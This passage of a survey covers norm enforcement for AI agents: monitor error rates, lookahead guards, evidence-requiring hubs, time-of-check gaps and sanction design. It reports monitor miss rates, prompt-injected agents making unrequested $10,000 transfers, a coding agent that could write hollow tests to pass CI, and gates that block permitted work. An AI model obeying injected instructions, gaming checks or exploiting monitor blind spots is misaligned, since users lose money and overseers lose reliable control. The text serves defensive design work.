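If each flag brings a fine, about 100 of the 118 fines will be for actions that complied. An agent that performs 1,000 actions and breaks no rule can expect ten fines, and it can reduce that number only by doing less. The share of correct flags also falls as behaviour improves. With 2 violations instead of 20, fewer than 2% of flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct with 20 violations, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 1% to about 0.18%. An institution with a monitor like this should investigate each flag before imposing a sanction.

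A monitor that rarely misjudges single actions can still wrongly flag many tasks. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) points out that one false alarm is enough to flag a whole compliant run. The paper tests a language model as a monitor on 114 recorded runs of multi-agent systems, which contain 1,709 calls to models and tools, or about 15 per run. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of calls independently, it would flag about 14% of compliant runs of that length. The monitor has to quote the policy clause and the evidence behind each suspicion. Ordinary code checks that the quotations are genuine, and the model then reviews its finding before confirming it.

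### Language models as monitors

Many norms for software agents cannot be checked by asking yes-or-no questions about a log. For example, whether a user "authorised" a deletion depends on what the user wrote, which language models can read. But *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports that existing guard models, built to catch unsafe behaviour, fail to generalise to detecting violations of particular policies. It introduces a benchmark and a small model for this task.

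Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the most detailed error rates, which come from the company's tests of its own monitor for Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. The monitor is a language model that checks each potentially harmful action before it takes effect. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The designers chose to treat the agent as a black box, leaving out its explanations so that it could not persuade the monitor to make a bad decision.

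A fast filter, tuned to err towards blocking, first checks each action. If the filter flags an action, the same model reasons about it at length.

| | Permitted actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check removes most false alarms but lets more violations through. If 20 of every 10,000 actions were violations, as in the earlier calculation, about 2% of the fast filter's flags would be right, compared with about 29% of the full system's. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

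In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In the station program's terms, the monitor had the brute facts right but misapplied the counts-as rule.

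In this system, a false alarm only slightly disrupts a compliant agent's work. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. The system stops and turns to a human only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If no human is available, it ends the session.

Human reviewers may do much worse. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands during a coding session that included one clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the monitor blocked it in 937 cases (89%). Testers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, whereas the monitor's rate stayed constant. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and the comparison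 does not cover false alarms.

Miss rates can be much higher in harder cases. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The monitor missed 115 of 142 forbidden actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones (20%). This account is second-hand, and another language model made the reference judgements, with human verification. Even so, the gap between 17% and 81% suggests that a miss rate measured on one set of agents and tasks may be a poor predictor of the rate for the next agent to join.

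## Which unwanted states can be blocked

To block actions, an institution must be able to check every action before it takes effect and have a way to decide which to refuse. Electronic institutions, which are message-based systems modelled on auction houses, can check every action because agents can act only through messages that the institution delivers.

### Messages that have no effect

*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes software of the same name that runs electronic institutions. The software gives each agent a governor, a program that carries all messages between that agent and the institution. The governor forwards each message the agent wants to send to a scene manager, the program in charge of one activity, such as an auction. The scene manager checks whether the activity's protocol allows the message, given the stage the activity has reached and the values agents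 have stated so far. If the message is valid, the scene manager updates its record and passes the message to the recipients' governors. If not, nobody receives the message, and the sender is told that it failed. In the paper's example market, the scene manager rejected a bid from a buyer called BIGWire for 0 units at 18 euros.

To take part in an electronic institution, an agent only needs to be able to open a communication channel to its governor. Ceballos, Noriega and Cantu write in *Dispatching Agents in Electronic Institutions* that the governor enables a change in the institution's state if and only if it admits a valid message from its agent.

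The institution can block unwanted changes to its state because that state is a data structure that only its software can change. *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, compares this to chess by post, where players move by sending messages. An illegal move leaves the position as it was, whatever the player intended. But the software can't block actions taken outside it, such as two buyers agreeing by telephone not to bid against each other.

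### What a guard is

The designer of an AMELI institution draws each protocol in advance, stage by stage, so the software can look up which messages are valid. But many norms only describe what should hold over time, such as "no robot ever runs out of charge in a corridor", so someone still has to work out which steps to refuse.

Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015), in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, study this problem for systems with finitely many states, each of which leads to at least one next state. A history is the finite path the system has taken so far, and a run is an infinite path. A norm divides runs into good and bad ones. A guard is a function G that takes a history h and returns G(h), the set of states the system may enter next. Leaving aside norms that no run satisfies, they define four properties:

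- A guard is deadlock-free if G(h) is never empty for any history the guard allows.
- A deadlock-free guard enforces a norm if every run it allows is good.
- It enforces the norm perfectly if it allows all the good runs and no others.
- It enforces the norm optimally if no other deadlock-free guard allows all the same runs and more, with every run still good.

The deadlock-freeness requirement excludes guards that enforce a norm only by leaving the system stuck, as happens with the passenger on the platform in the station program.

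The main tool is the canonical guard, which allows a step if at least one good run continues through it. If this guard is deadlock-free and enforces the norm, it is optimal. If it fails to enforce the norm, no guard can enforce that norm perfectly.

Once the system reaches a point from which every continuation is bad, the canonical guard has nothing to allow. Alechina and colleagues prove that no deadlock-free guard can enforce the norm from then on, even one that can compute the entire future, so the guard has to act while a good continuation still exists.

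### The robot in the corridor

For example, a robot is at the entrance to a one-way corridor. Crossing takes four steps, but the robot has charge for three. It cannot turn back once inside, and standing still uses as much charge as moving. It can recharge at the entrance. The unwanted state is a robot with an empty battery inside the corridor.

A guard that looks one step ahead checks the robot's next state against the norm. After one step the robot would be in the corridor with two units of charge, which the norm permits, so the guard lets it in. Once inside, the robot will run out of charge before it reaches the exit, whatever it does. A longer lookahead changes the guard's decision only if it extends to the step where the battery is empty.

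| Steps of lookahead | Decision at the entrance | When the guard has nothing left to allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lets the robot in | after two steps, with one unit of charge left |
| 2 | lets the robot in | after one step, with two units left |
| 3 | refuses entry | never, because the robot can recharge |

An example in the paper has the same pattern. The guard enforces the norm perfectly with a lookahead of three, but with a lookahead of two it lets the system enter a dead end. In the formal model, the system halts when the guard has nothing left to allow, but the real robot's battery keeps draining.

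The guard can also do the long calculation in advance. It starts with a list of the states that violate the norm, adds every state from which all next steps lead to a state on the list, and repeats this until nothing new appears. In the corridor, it first lists the states with an empty battery, then any position with one unit of charge and more than one step to go, then any with two units and more than two steps to go. The entrance with three units stays off the list because the robot can recharge there. At run time the guard only has to check whether the next state is on the list, so it can refuse entry with one step of lookahead.

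### Safety norms and liveness norms

The corridor norm is a safety norm, which Alechina and colleagues define as a formula built with "always" and "next". They prove that for any safety norm and any finite system, one can compute a lookahead with which the canonical guard enforces the norm perfectly, provided the system starts in a state from which the norm can still be kept. For a norm of the form "p always holds", the lookahead need not exceed the number of states, because a run that keeps p true forever in a finite system must eventually repeat a state, and a search of that length will find the loop if there is one.

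The list method applies only to state-based safety norms, which require every state to satisfy a condition on that state and a fixed number of steps after it. A guard with such a list enforces these norms perfectly by looking one step ahead. Computing the list takes time proportional to the number of states multiplied by the number of transitions. This is practical for one corridor but not for a warehouse, where ten robots on a hundred squares have up to 10²⁰ joint positions.

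A guard needs neither the list nor a long lookahead if the system starts in a state where p holds and can always stay in its current state. Checking only the next state is then enough to enforce "p always holds" perfectly. The platform that Alpha and Beta use meets these conditions for the norm against unapproved transfers, because a file stays where it is unless someone sends it. The corridor is difficult because standing still there is not safe.

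Liveness norms, which Alechina and colleagues build with "eventually" and "until", by contrast cannot always be enforced perfectly or even optimally. Take again the norm that an agent must eventually return a file, and suppose that at each step the agent either keeps the file or returns it for good. A guard that allows only an immediate return enforces the norm, but it also excludes the good runs in which the agent returns the file later. A guard that always allows both options excludes no runs, not even the one in which the agent keeps the file forever. The canonical guard is of this kind, because the agent could still return the file after any finite delay. No guard enforces this norm perfectly, because one that works has to end the waiting at some point and so excludes later returns. None enforces it optimally either, because a guard that ended the waiting one step later would allow more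 good runs.

Liveness norms cannot always be enforced perfectly. The canonical guard can enforce any liveness norm that the system can satisfy, provided the guard's lookahead has the right length, but in general this enforcement is neither perfect nor optimal. Each starting state has a smallest number of steps in which the system can fulfil the norm. The required lookahead is the largest of these numbers, and it never exceeds the number of states multiplied by the length of the formula.

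For these norms, more lookahead can make a guard worse. In the file example, the right lookahead is one step, which forces the agent to return the file immediately. With two steps, the guard would let the agent keep the file for one more step because the agent could still return it on the step after. The same would be true after every delay, so the agent would never have to return the file. This also leaves a gap in the general result, which uses a single lookahead for all starting states. If one starting state is one step from the goal and another is two steps away, a lookahead of two lets an agent that starts at the nearer one put off its duty forever, if it can wait there. A designer can close the gap by setting a deadline at the start.

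All these results, like the method for inferring unobserved moves, assume a complete map of what the agents can do, which nobody has for a language-model agent with access to a computer. *ProbGuard* (2025) instead uses a Markov chain, a model that assigns a probability to each transition between states. In driving tests, it warned of traffic violations and collisions up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that raised no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds ahead at stricter thresholds. Such a warning gives the institution time to intervene, but unlike a correct list of doomed states, it does not rule out the violation.

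### A gate cannot make an agent act

Another problem with duties is that blocking every alternative makes an agent fulfil its duty in the model, but not necessarily in practice. In the model, the system always moves to some next state, so if the guard removes every transition except "return the file", the agent returns the file. A real agent can do nothing, so it can keep the file even if the guard refuses every other message it sends.

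Ceballos and colleagues used a platform for electronic institutions that could not force an agent to act, or even to move from one activity to another, so an activity could stall because a participant was absent or silent. They proposed a dispatcher, an agent belonging to the institution that invites suitable agents into the stalled activity and starts new agents if too few are available. The invited agents can still refuse. The dispatcher helps when any suitable agent could do the job, but not when a particular agent has to fulfill an obligation.

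*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) makes the distinction precise for European privacy law. In the paper, a program called an enforcer supervises a data-processing system. The enforcer can stop the system's "suppressable" actions and make its "causable" actions happen. If the system always checks with the enforcer before it uses personal data, the enforcer can stop any use without prior consent. Stopping actions doesn't help with the duty to erase data, which the enforcer can guarantee only if the system gives it an interface for deleting the data.

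The operator of Alpha and Beta's platform can therefore enforce the deletion of a file in a platform folder by deleting the file, but it cannot delete a copy on Beta's own servers. Even suppression has limits there, since *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) points out that a monitor may be unable to suppress a program's internal computations. The operator cannot stop Beta's agent from using what it has already read.

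An institution can sometimes work around an agent's failure to act. In the auction house that d'Inverno and colleagues describe, the auctioneer's declaration that the goods are sold triggers the transfer from the buyer's account, so the buyer doesn't have to remember to pay. AMELI can also attach a timeout to a stage of an activity, so that the activity moves on if nobody sends a valid message in time. This stops a silent agent from holding up the others, though its duty remains undone. An institution can also refuse an agent something it wants until it has done its duty, much as it might hold back a risky action until evidence arrives. Whether this gives the agent enough reason to act depends on the agent. Blocking doesn't help when the institution can neither perform the duty itself nor do without it. Grossi and colleagues say, for example, that a norm requiring library books to be returned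 within two weeks cannot be regimented.

### States that change by themselves

Software cannot block a rise in room temperature the way it can refuse to write an entry. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* illustrates this with an invented example set on a summer afternoon in an office building, where no occupied room may exceed 28°C. The electricity grid's agent asks the building to use 120 kilowatts less between two and four o'clock. The building operator's agent proposes to save 150 kilowatts by letting the cooling water run three degrees warmer.

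Every command has to pass a checking program that uses a thermal model of the building. The model predicts a peak of 27.5°C on the top floor, and its predictions are accurate to within 1.2 degrees 95% of the time. The program adds this margin, gets 28.7°C and refuses the command. The operator's agent then proposes a two-degree rise with extra cooling beforehand, which saves 120 kilowatts. The predicted peak is now 26.7°C, or 27.9°C with the margin, and the program accepts. The exchange takes 47 seconds.

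A command can pass this check and still push a room above 28°C, because the model may omit a disturbance or be wrong by more than the margin. If the model's errors are symmetric, this happens about one time in forty when the predicted peak is 26.8°C.

Refusing a command does not guarantee safety either. On the file platform, a refusal leaves the file where it was, but in a building it leaves the cooling on its previous setting, which may let the rooms overheat. The paper therefore requires monitoring after each accepted command and a certified fallback schedule that the building can safely follow whenever the program refuses a change. The guard had to stop the robot at the entrance because the robot has no such fallback once it is halfway down the corridor.

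### Permitted actions that add up

Suppose two agents each ask to draw 60 units from a supply of 100. Either request is acceptable alone. If the guard compares each request with the full supply, it approves both, for a total of 120 units. The supply then runs out even though neither agent has broken a rule.

To prevent this, the guard needs a running record. After the first approval, the record shows 40 units, and the guard refuses the second request. The guard must also update the record before checking the next request. If two requests arrive together and it checks both before updating, it finds 100 units each time and approves both. *Bounded Agents* (2026) builds both requirements into a guard for AI agents that prohibits certain pairs of action types. The infrastructure holds the record of past actions, so an agent cannot reset or forge it, and concurrent requests must be admitted one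 at a time. Under these conditions, if every unwanted outcome requires at least one of the prohibited pairs, no sequence of individually admissible actions can produce such an outcome. The record covers only one session, so two agents that draw on the same supply in separate sessions would need a shared record.

A record prevents the overdraft but doesn't settle which agent should get the 60 units. If the guard serves whoever asks first, each agent has a reason to ask early and for more than it needs. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* warns that agents could race in this way for a building's spare cooling or electrical capacity, since every accepted command leaves less for later ones. It concludes that the checking program needs a rule for dividing the capacity.

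*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a language-model agent whose individually authorised actions could together exceed what a user had consented to, and in 22 of 60 trials they did. A guard that checked only whether each action fitted the user's task made no measurable difference, but a guard that considered the actions in combination eliminated the failures.

Some norms provably cannot be enforced by a guard that judges each run separately. For example, a scheduling assistant may tell others when its user is free, but its offers must not depend on why the user is busy. Suppose the user has the same free slots in two runs, but the assistant offers Tuesday when the busy hour is an ordinary meeting and Thursday when it is a confidential job interview. Only comparing the runs shows that the reason influenced the offer. Each run complies when judged alone, so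 flagging either one would be a false alarm. A guard that never raises false alarms therefore detects none of these violations, however much it can compute. An institution that controls access to the calendar can prevent them more simply by giving the assistant the free slots and withholding the reasons.

### Letting the action happen and undoing it

Sometimes nobody can tell whether an action is forbidden until it has happened. Under the norm against throwing a six, for example, the institution can let players throw and then cancel each six. When an institution checks a condition on an action against the action's result, Grossi and colleagues call the condition a "retarded precondition".

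They write the idea with a new kind of action, φ | a, which means doing a in such a way that φ holds afterwards. Where an action a might lead to a violation, the institution adopts two rules:

- ⟨¬viol | a⟩⊤: it is possible to do a without ending in a violation.
- [viol | a]⊥: it is impossible to do a and end in a violation.

Ordinary regimentation would instead adopt [a]⊥, which rules out the action a altogether. In one example, a robotic arm pulls a block out from under two stacked blocks. The stack may stay intact or fall apart in various ways. The institution accepts the move only if the stack stays intact, whereas a rule fixed in advance would have to forbid moving any block that has another on top of it.

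The logic treats a cancelled action as if it had never happened. This is accurate only if nothing else responds to the action's result before the institution cancels it. A database can meet this condition by hiding an update from other users until it has checked the update for conflicts. A platform could likewise hold a transferred file in quarantine, where the recipient can't access it, until it has confirmed the approval. When this condition holds, checking and undoing actions protects as well as blocking does, and it allows actions that a block would have to forbid.

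If others can respond in the meantime, the institution may have to undo their actions as well. Suppose the players bet on each throw and one has already spent the winnings from a six at a shop. Cancelling the throw then means recovering the money from the shopkeeper, who wasn't playing.

How much the institution can undo also depends on the kind of fact. It can withdraw a status it granted. Grossi and colleagues mention a tax rule under which a country checks after three years whether someone who moved abroad has really left, and if not, retracts the consequences of leaving. The authorities can reassess the tax, but they can't change where the person lived. To undo a brute fact, the institution needs an action that reverses the effect and the power to carry it out. For example, it can refund a payment from an account it controls or restore a deleted document from a backup. The institution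 has to check actions beforehand to prevent states it can't reverse, such as someone having read a secret, an injury from a collision, or the office workers having spent an afternoon at 29°C.

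## Requiring outside evidence before a risky action

A guard can refuse an action only on grounds it can check, but the facts that determine whether an action is safe are often in someone else's records. For example, a command to release new software looks the same whether or not the software passed its tests. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes an institution that requires evidence of such facts before it allows a risky action, modeled on the regulation of doctors. Nobody monitors a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for dangerous interactions and a valid registration, each confirmed by a separate authority.

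Under the proposal, an agent can plan however it likes, but only a program called the hub can carry out the designated actions. The agent obtains the hub's permission in four steps.

1. The agent declares an intent, such as deploying software to production. The hub returns a random identifier for this one request and a list of the statements it needs.
2. The agent collects the statements from independent sources. Each source checks one condition and signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, which stops matching if anyone alters the text.
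3. The agent submits the statements. The hub verifies them and applies a fixed policy, which refuses whatever it does not expressly permit.
4. If the policy permits the action, the hub performs it or gives the agent a signed permission for that action alone. It records the decision and the evidence in a log that exposes later tampering.

The hub publishes its requirements in a form agents can read at run time, so an operator can add a governed action without changing any agent. This suits black-box agents, which only have to read the requirements and fetch the statements.

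### A deployment request

In the main example, an agent has finished a new feature and wants to deploy it. The hub issues the identifier int-7f3a and asks for three statements. One comes from the continuous-integration (CI) service, which builds the code and runs its tests, one from the code-review system and one from a security scanner. The policy permits deployment only if

- the tests passed and cover at least 80% of the code;
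- at least two reviewers approved the code and no review comment is unresolved;
- the scanner found no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities.

The CI statement in the paper reports passing tests and 94.2% coverage, and it expires at 12:05. We add two approvals, no open comments and a clean scan, then vary one thing at a time. The agent submits everything at 12:03 unless the table gives another time.

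| Submission | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| As described | permitted | meets every condition |
| Coverage of exactly 80% | permitted | the policy requires "at least" 80% |
| Coverage of 79.9% | refused | below the threshold |
| One approval | refused | two required |
| One unresolved comment | refused | none allowed |
| One high-severity vulnerability | refused | none allowed |
| Ten medium-severity vulnerabilities | permitted | the policy has no condition on these |
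| Submitted at 12:06 | refused | the CI statement has expired |
| Scan issued for intent int-52c1 | refused | the statement belongs to another request |
| No code-review statement | refused | incomplete |
| Agent raised coverage from 76% to 94.2% | refused | the signature no longer matches |

The last four submissions fail before the hub checks the policy. An agent can fetch a new statement if its old one has expired, but it has to fix the code if there is a high-severity vulnerability.

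The identifier stops an agent from reusing last week's clean scan, but the CI statement in the example gives a test result and a coverage figure without naming the version of the code. An agent could therefore have one version tested and deploy another, unless the hub fixes the version when it issues the identifier and every source reports on that version. *Cognitive Admission Control* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a similar system that issues a permission for one exact action with all its parameters.

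### Facts the agent cannot make up

Checking the form of a tool call means checking the tool's name and parameters, which can both be correct even when the build is broken. The hub bases its decision on the state of the build, as reported in signed statements from services. The agent can withhold a statement, in which case the hub refuses the call, but it cannot forge one because it does not have the services' signing keys.

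It matters where the evidence comes from. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of guards that block a change to a record if the record's version number has changed. When the guards relied on the version number that the language model wrote into its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes, compared with none when they used the number that the surrounding software had recorded.

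Agents also often act before they have the facts. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave ten combinations of model and agent software 131 tasks that each called for one action, such as refunding a duplicate charge. When agents acted, they did so before establishing the required evidence 37% to 67% of the time, depending on the combination. Once agents had the evidence, nine of the ten combinations succeeded at least 93% of the time. In a separate test of three combinations, agents still acted about half the time when the experimenters made a decisive record unavailable. These tests show a need for a hub, but they didn't include one, so they don't show that it would help.

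An agent can still influence the facts that outside evidence is based on. A coding agent often writes the tests as well as the code, and it could write tests that run 94% of the code but check almost nothing. The CI service would then correctly report that the tests passed. Two human reviewers might notice the weak tests, which is a reason to require evidence that the agent had no part in producing.

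### Unlisted actions, bad sources and mistaken policies

The hub governs only the actions someone has classified as risky. If deployment is classified as risky but changing a production setting is not, an agent may be able to switch on untested code without presenting evidence. He and Yu point out that even read-only actions can be risky, since they may disclose data.

The sources may be wrong or compromised. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a valid signature shows who produced a statement, but not that its claims are true or that it includes every relevant fact. In the deployment example, each fact has a single source, so an intruder who controls the CI service can get failing code past the test condition, although they cannot invent the two approvals.

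Asking several sources about the same fact helps only if they do not share a fault. He and Yu simulated a switch to a backup database. Three sources had approved the switch, but one fault could affect all three. Their policy required that no single fault could corrupt the approval, and the system refused the switch in all 30 trials. A comparison system that rechecked the current data but lacked this rule allowed 30 harmful switches. The rule relies on the designer's list of shared faults, so it cannot detect one that nobody knew about.

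The policy may also be mistaken. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn written company policies into rules for a gate that checks each tool call before it runs. Given the instruction to authenticate the user before any action, the model produced a rule that also blocked the two lookups needed for authentication, so no conversation could proceed. Without automatic checks on the rules, 8 of the 14 rules for an airline could not have worked. People soon notice a rule that blocks everything, but they may not notice an omission, such as the missing condition on medium-severity vulnerabilities, until it causes harm.

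### The gap between check and action

The hub acts on a fact some time after a source has checked it. Security researchers call this gap "time of check to time of use". *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes it in language-model agents. An agent may read a calendar in one step and rely on what it read in a later step, after someone has changed the calendar.

Expiry times on evidence reduce the risk that a fact changes after the agent checks it, but they don't eliminate it. Suppose a fact changes once a day at a random moment. The chance that it changes within a given five-minute window is 5/1,440, or about 0.35%. A one-minute window reduces this to 0.07%, but the agent then has one minute to collect and submit all the evidence.

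Zheng and colleagues measured the effect on a working database with 16 kinds of operation, such as granting a role or deleting a file. One arrangement, like the hub, checked authorisation in a separate system before carrying out the operation. When the experimenters timed changes to fall between the check and the operation, 9.1% of all decisions led to unsafe results. Revocation of authority was one of the eleven test conditions, so we would expect this rate if the check missed every revocation. When the timing was left to chance, the rate was at most 0.5%. Failures should therefore be rare by coincidence but much more common when an opponent can choose the timing.

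The hub could check the current state again just before acting. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), another proposal from that June, does this and refuses the action if the state differs from the evidence by more than the policy allows. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a guard that refused whenever the record's version had changed blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe. A guard that rechecked the safety conditions themselves, in the same database operation as the change, blocked none of the safe actions and allowed no change that was unsafe under those conditions. However, it missed all five dangers that the conditions didn't cover. This method also requires the facts and the action to be in the same database, which is rarely true of evidence from independent organisations.

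### Correct paperwork for a bad purpose

A doctor can write a valid prescription for an illegitimate purpose. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent can similarly declare a proper action for the wrong reason, or split a harmful goal into steps that each have the right evidence.

Yu and colleagues observed a version of this in simulated banking. They attacked the agent with prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads. Their gate allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or had dealt with before, and no money reached the attacker's account. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, however, the agent followed the attacker's instructions and paid one of the user's known payees. With a second model this happened in 11 of 140 runs, and in one task the agent made four transfers of $10,000 although the user had only asked a question. All these payments satisfied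 the rule about recipients, so to stop them the policy would have to require evidence that the user had requested that particular payment.

### What gates cost in practice

Salfeld-Nebgen offers a proof of concept with worked examples but does not measure whether it reduces harm. Measurements exist for several other systems from 2026, but they cover only parts of the design. The work by He and Yu used signed statements without language models, while the tests with language models used gates that read records within a single system.

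These gates can help agents finish their work. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested four gates on 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks in which the booking software does not block forbidden changes. The gates raised the success rate of a small model, GPT-4o mini, from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with three times as many runs produced almost the same gain. A forbidden change usually ruins the final booking, so blocking it gives the agent a chance to find a permitted solution. But in one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

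Individual gates varied greatly in quality. The cancellation gate blocked 161 requests, all correctly. The baggage gate blocked 42, including 40 changes that the correct solution required.

Yu and colleagues also found that the share of airline-task runs that succeeded without breaking any of the rules they measured rose from 32.4% to 47.6%. But their tests in four other settings show that a gate can have serious drawbacks when nobody is attacking.

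| Setting | Successful attacks, without and with gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Team chat | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Travel booking | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Email, files and calendar | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

The requirement interferes with ordinary work mainly when that work involves targets the agent discovers by reading. When a user asks the agent to pay a bill and only the bill contains the account number, the gate blocks the payment, because an attacker's account number would arrive in the same way. A signed statement from a trusted register of suppliers could distinguish a genuine account number from an attacker's, but the gate had no such source.

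Missing evidence also blocks safe actions. In He and Yu's simulation, the system refused all 30 safe database switches for which a source was unavailable. In another 30 trials, the evidence was missing at first but obtainable, and the system requested it and completed every switch.

Replacing the fixed policy with a model's judgement does not necessarily reduce these losses. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compared gates on simulated banking tasks. Among runs with known outcomes, agents completed 121 of 260 when the gate checked only the form of each call, 81 of 263 when a language model also judged the calls, and 70 of 263 when a classifier did so instead. Part of the loss came from a size limit that withheld actions before either judge saw them. In separate test cases that lacked required evidence, the language model approved 6 of 107 requests and the classifier approved 36 of 108.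 A hub that checks for completeness refuses every request that lacks a listed statement.

The information the gate returns after blocking an action affects whether the agent retries it. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions that had become unsafe and measured how often the models retried. Models retried 48.2% of the time when told only that the version had changed and given a possibly outdated copy of the record, compared with 1.6% when told which condition had failed and its current value.

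The checks themselves take little time. Airline runs averaged 21.3 seconds with Yu and colleagues' gate, 20.1 seconds without it, and 37.1 seconds when a language model checked each change. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that its policy checks changed average running time by less than 7%. He and Yu's system typically took 5 to 27 milliseconds to process one to eight signed statements, not counting the time to obtain them. In the deployment example, obtaining them is likely to be the main delay, since two people have to read the code before they can approve it.

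## Sanctions that make compliance the better choice

If Alpha's agent emails the confidential file to Beta instead of using the platform, no gate can stop it, and the operator can respond only after finding out. A sanction is meant to deter the agent by ensuring that it would lose more than it gains from the violation.

Sanctions can also repair the effects of a violation. *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2008) describes a Dutch auction, in which the auctioneer lowers the price until somebody buys. If nobody accepts within a set time, the auctioneer must announce a lower price by a deadline. An auctioneer who misses the deadline has to pay a fine, and the software running the auction may announce the price itself and lower the auctioneer's public reputation. Announcing the price lets the auction continue, while the fine and the lost reputation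 give the auctioneer a reason to be on time. The auctioneer can refuse to pay the fine but cannot prevent the loss of reputation.

### The governance graph

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, propose organising sanctions in a governance graph, a public list of the standings an agent can have, the moves between them, and the evidence and sanctions attached to each move. The smallest version has two standings, Active and Suspended. A version with four might look like this on Alpha and Beta's platform:

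| Standing | Effect on the agent | After another violation | Way back to Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | may use every service | Warning | |
| Warning | closer monitoring | Fined | thirty days without a violation |
| Fined | pays a fine | Suspended | credits earned by good conduct |
| Suspended | cannot transfer files | | formal review |

A public file called the manifest contains the rules. A program called the Oracle checks the platform's records against these rules and reports evidence of violations. Another program, the Controller, then changes the agent's standing and applies the sanction. In a companion paper also titled *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built a version of this system and tested it on language-model firms in a simulated market. Their Controller can take only the actions the manifest lists, and it records each one in a permanent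 log.

The rules follow the institutional grammar, which the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published in 1995 for analysing human institutions. The platform's rule about files has these parts:

| Part | Question | Platform rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | who? | any agent on the platform |
| Deontic | must, may or must not? | must not |
| Aim | do what? | transfer |
| Object | to what? | a confidential file |
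| Condition | when? | when its owner has not approved |
| Or else | with what consequence? | Active → Warning, Warning → Fined, Fined → Suspended |

In this grammar, a statement without an "or else" is a norm and one with it is a rule, although most researchers who study multi-agent systems call both norms. Pierucci and colleagues count instructions in a model's prompt as norms in this narrower sense, because an agent follows them only if its training or goals incline it to.

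The parts of a rule are easy to mix up. In the companion paper's main example, a firm must choose its production independently, and the condition for this duty is that the Oracle detects evidence of collusion. Under a literal reading, a firm that colludes undetected has broken no rule. The condition should define when the duty applies, and the evidence should trigger the move from Active to Warning.

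### When a sanction deters

Suppose an agent earns 1,000 a round by violating a norm and 800 by complying. Violating therefore gains it 200. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give this condition for deterring it:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the gain, p is the probability that the institution detects the violation and acts on it, and S is the loss if it does. The fines in their market are 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, which is 350, 750 or 1,000 for this agent.

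| Fine | Detection needed to deter | Violator's average earnings at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 57% | 825 |
| 750 | 27% | 625 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 500 |

At 50% detection, the smallest fine leaves the violator with 825 on average, which is more than the 800 it would earn by complying. At 57%, the two choices pay the same. Below 20%, even taking the whole round's profit is not enough, and the institution needs a further penalty such as suspension.

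Pierucci and colleagues require only that the sanction exceed the largest gain any agent can make by violating. This condition leaves out the probability of detection, so it is correct only if the institution catches every violation. A fine of 201 would satisfy it in this example, but at 57% detection a violator would pay only about 115 on average.

Both conditions also leave out false alarms. If the institution wrongly fines a compliant agent with probability q, complying has an expected cost too, and the condition becomes (p − q)S ≥ Δπ. With a fine of 350 and a 10% chance of a wrongful fine, the probability of detection has to reach 67% instead of 57%.

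### A gain per round and a detection probability per window

The condition pS ≥ Δπ has a problem with its units. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues define Δπ as the gain in one round, but p as the probability of detection within a monitoring window of unspecified length. S is the total loss after detection, with later losses counted for less. The comparison is sound if the window is one round long or if the agent violates only once. But the institution in the paper looks for firms that divide a market between them over many rounds.

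Suppose the window lasts five rounds and the agent violates in all of them. It gains 1,000. If the institution detects this with 57% probability and responds with one fine of 350, the expected loss is 200. The stated condition is met, yet violating leaves the agent 800 better off. For a window of w rounds, the condition should be

pS ≥ wΔπ

if later gains count as much as earlier ones. With five rounds and 57% detection, the total sanction has to be at least 1,750. A series of fines followed by a suspension could reach that figure, but the designer has to add them up over the same period as the gains.

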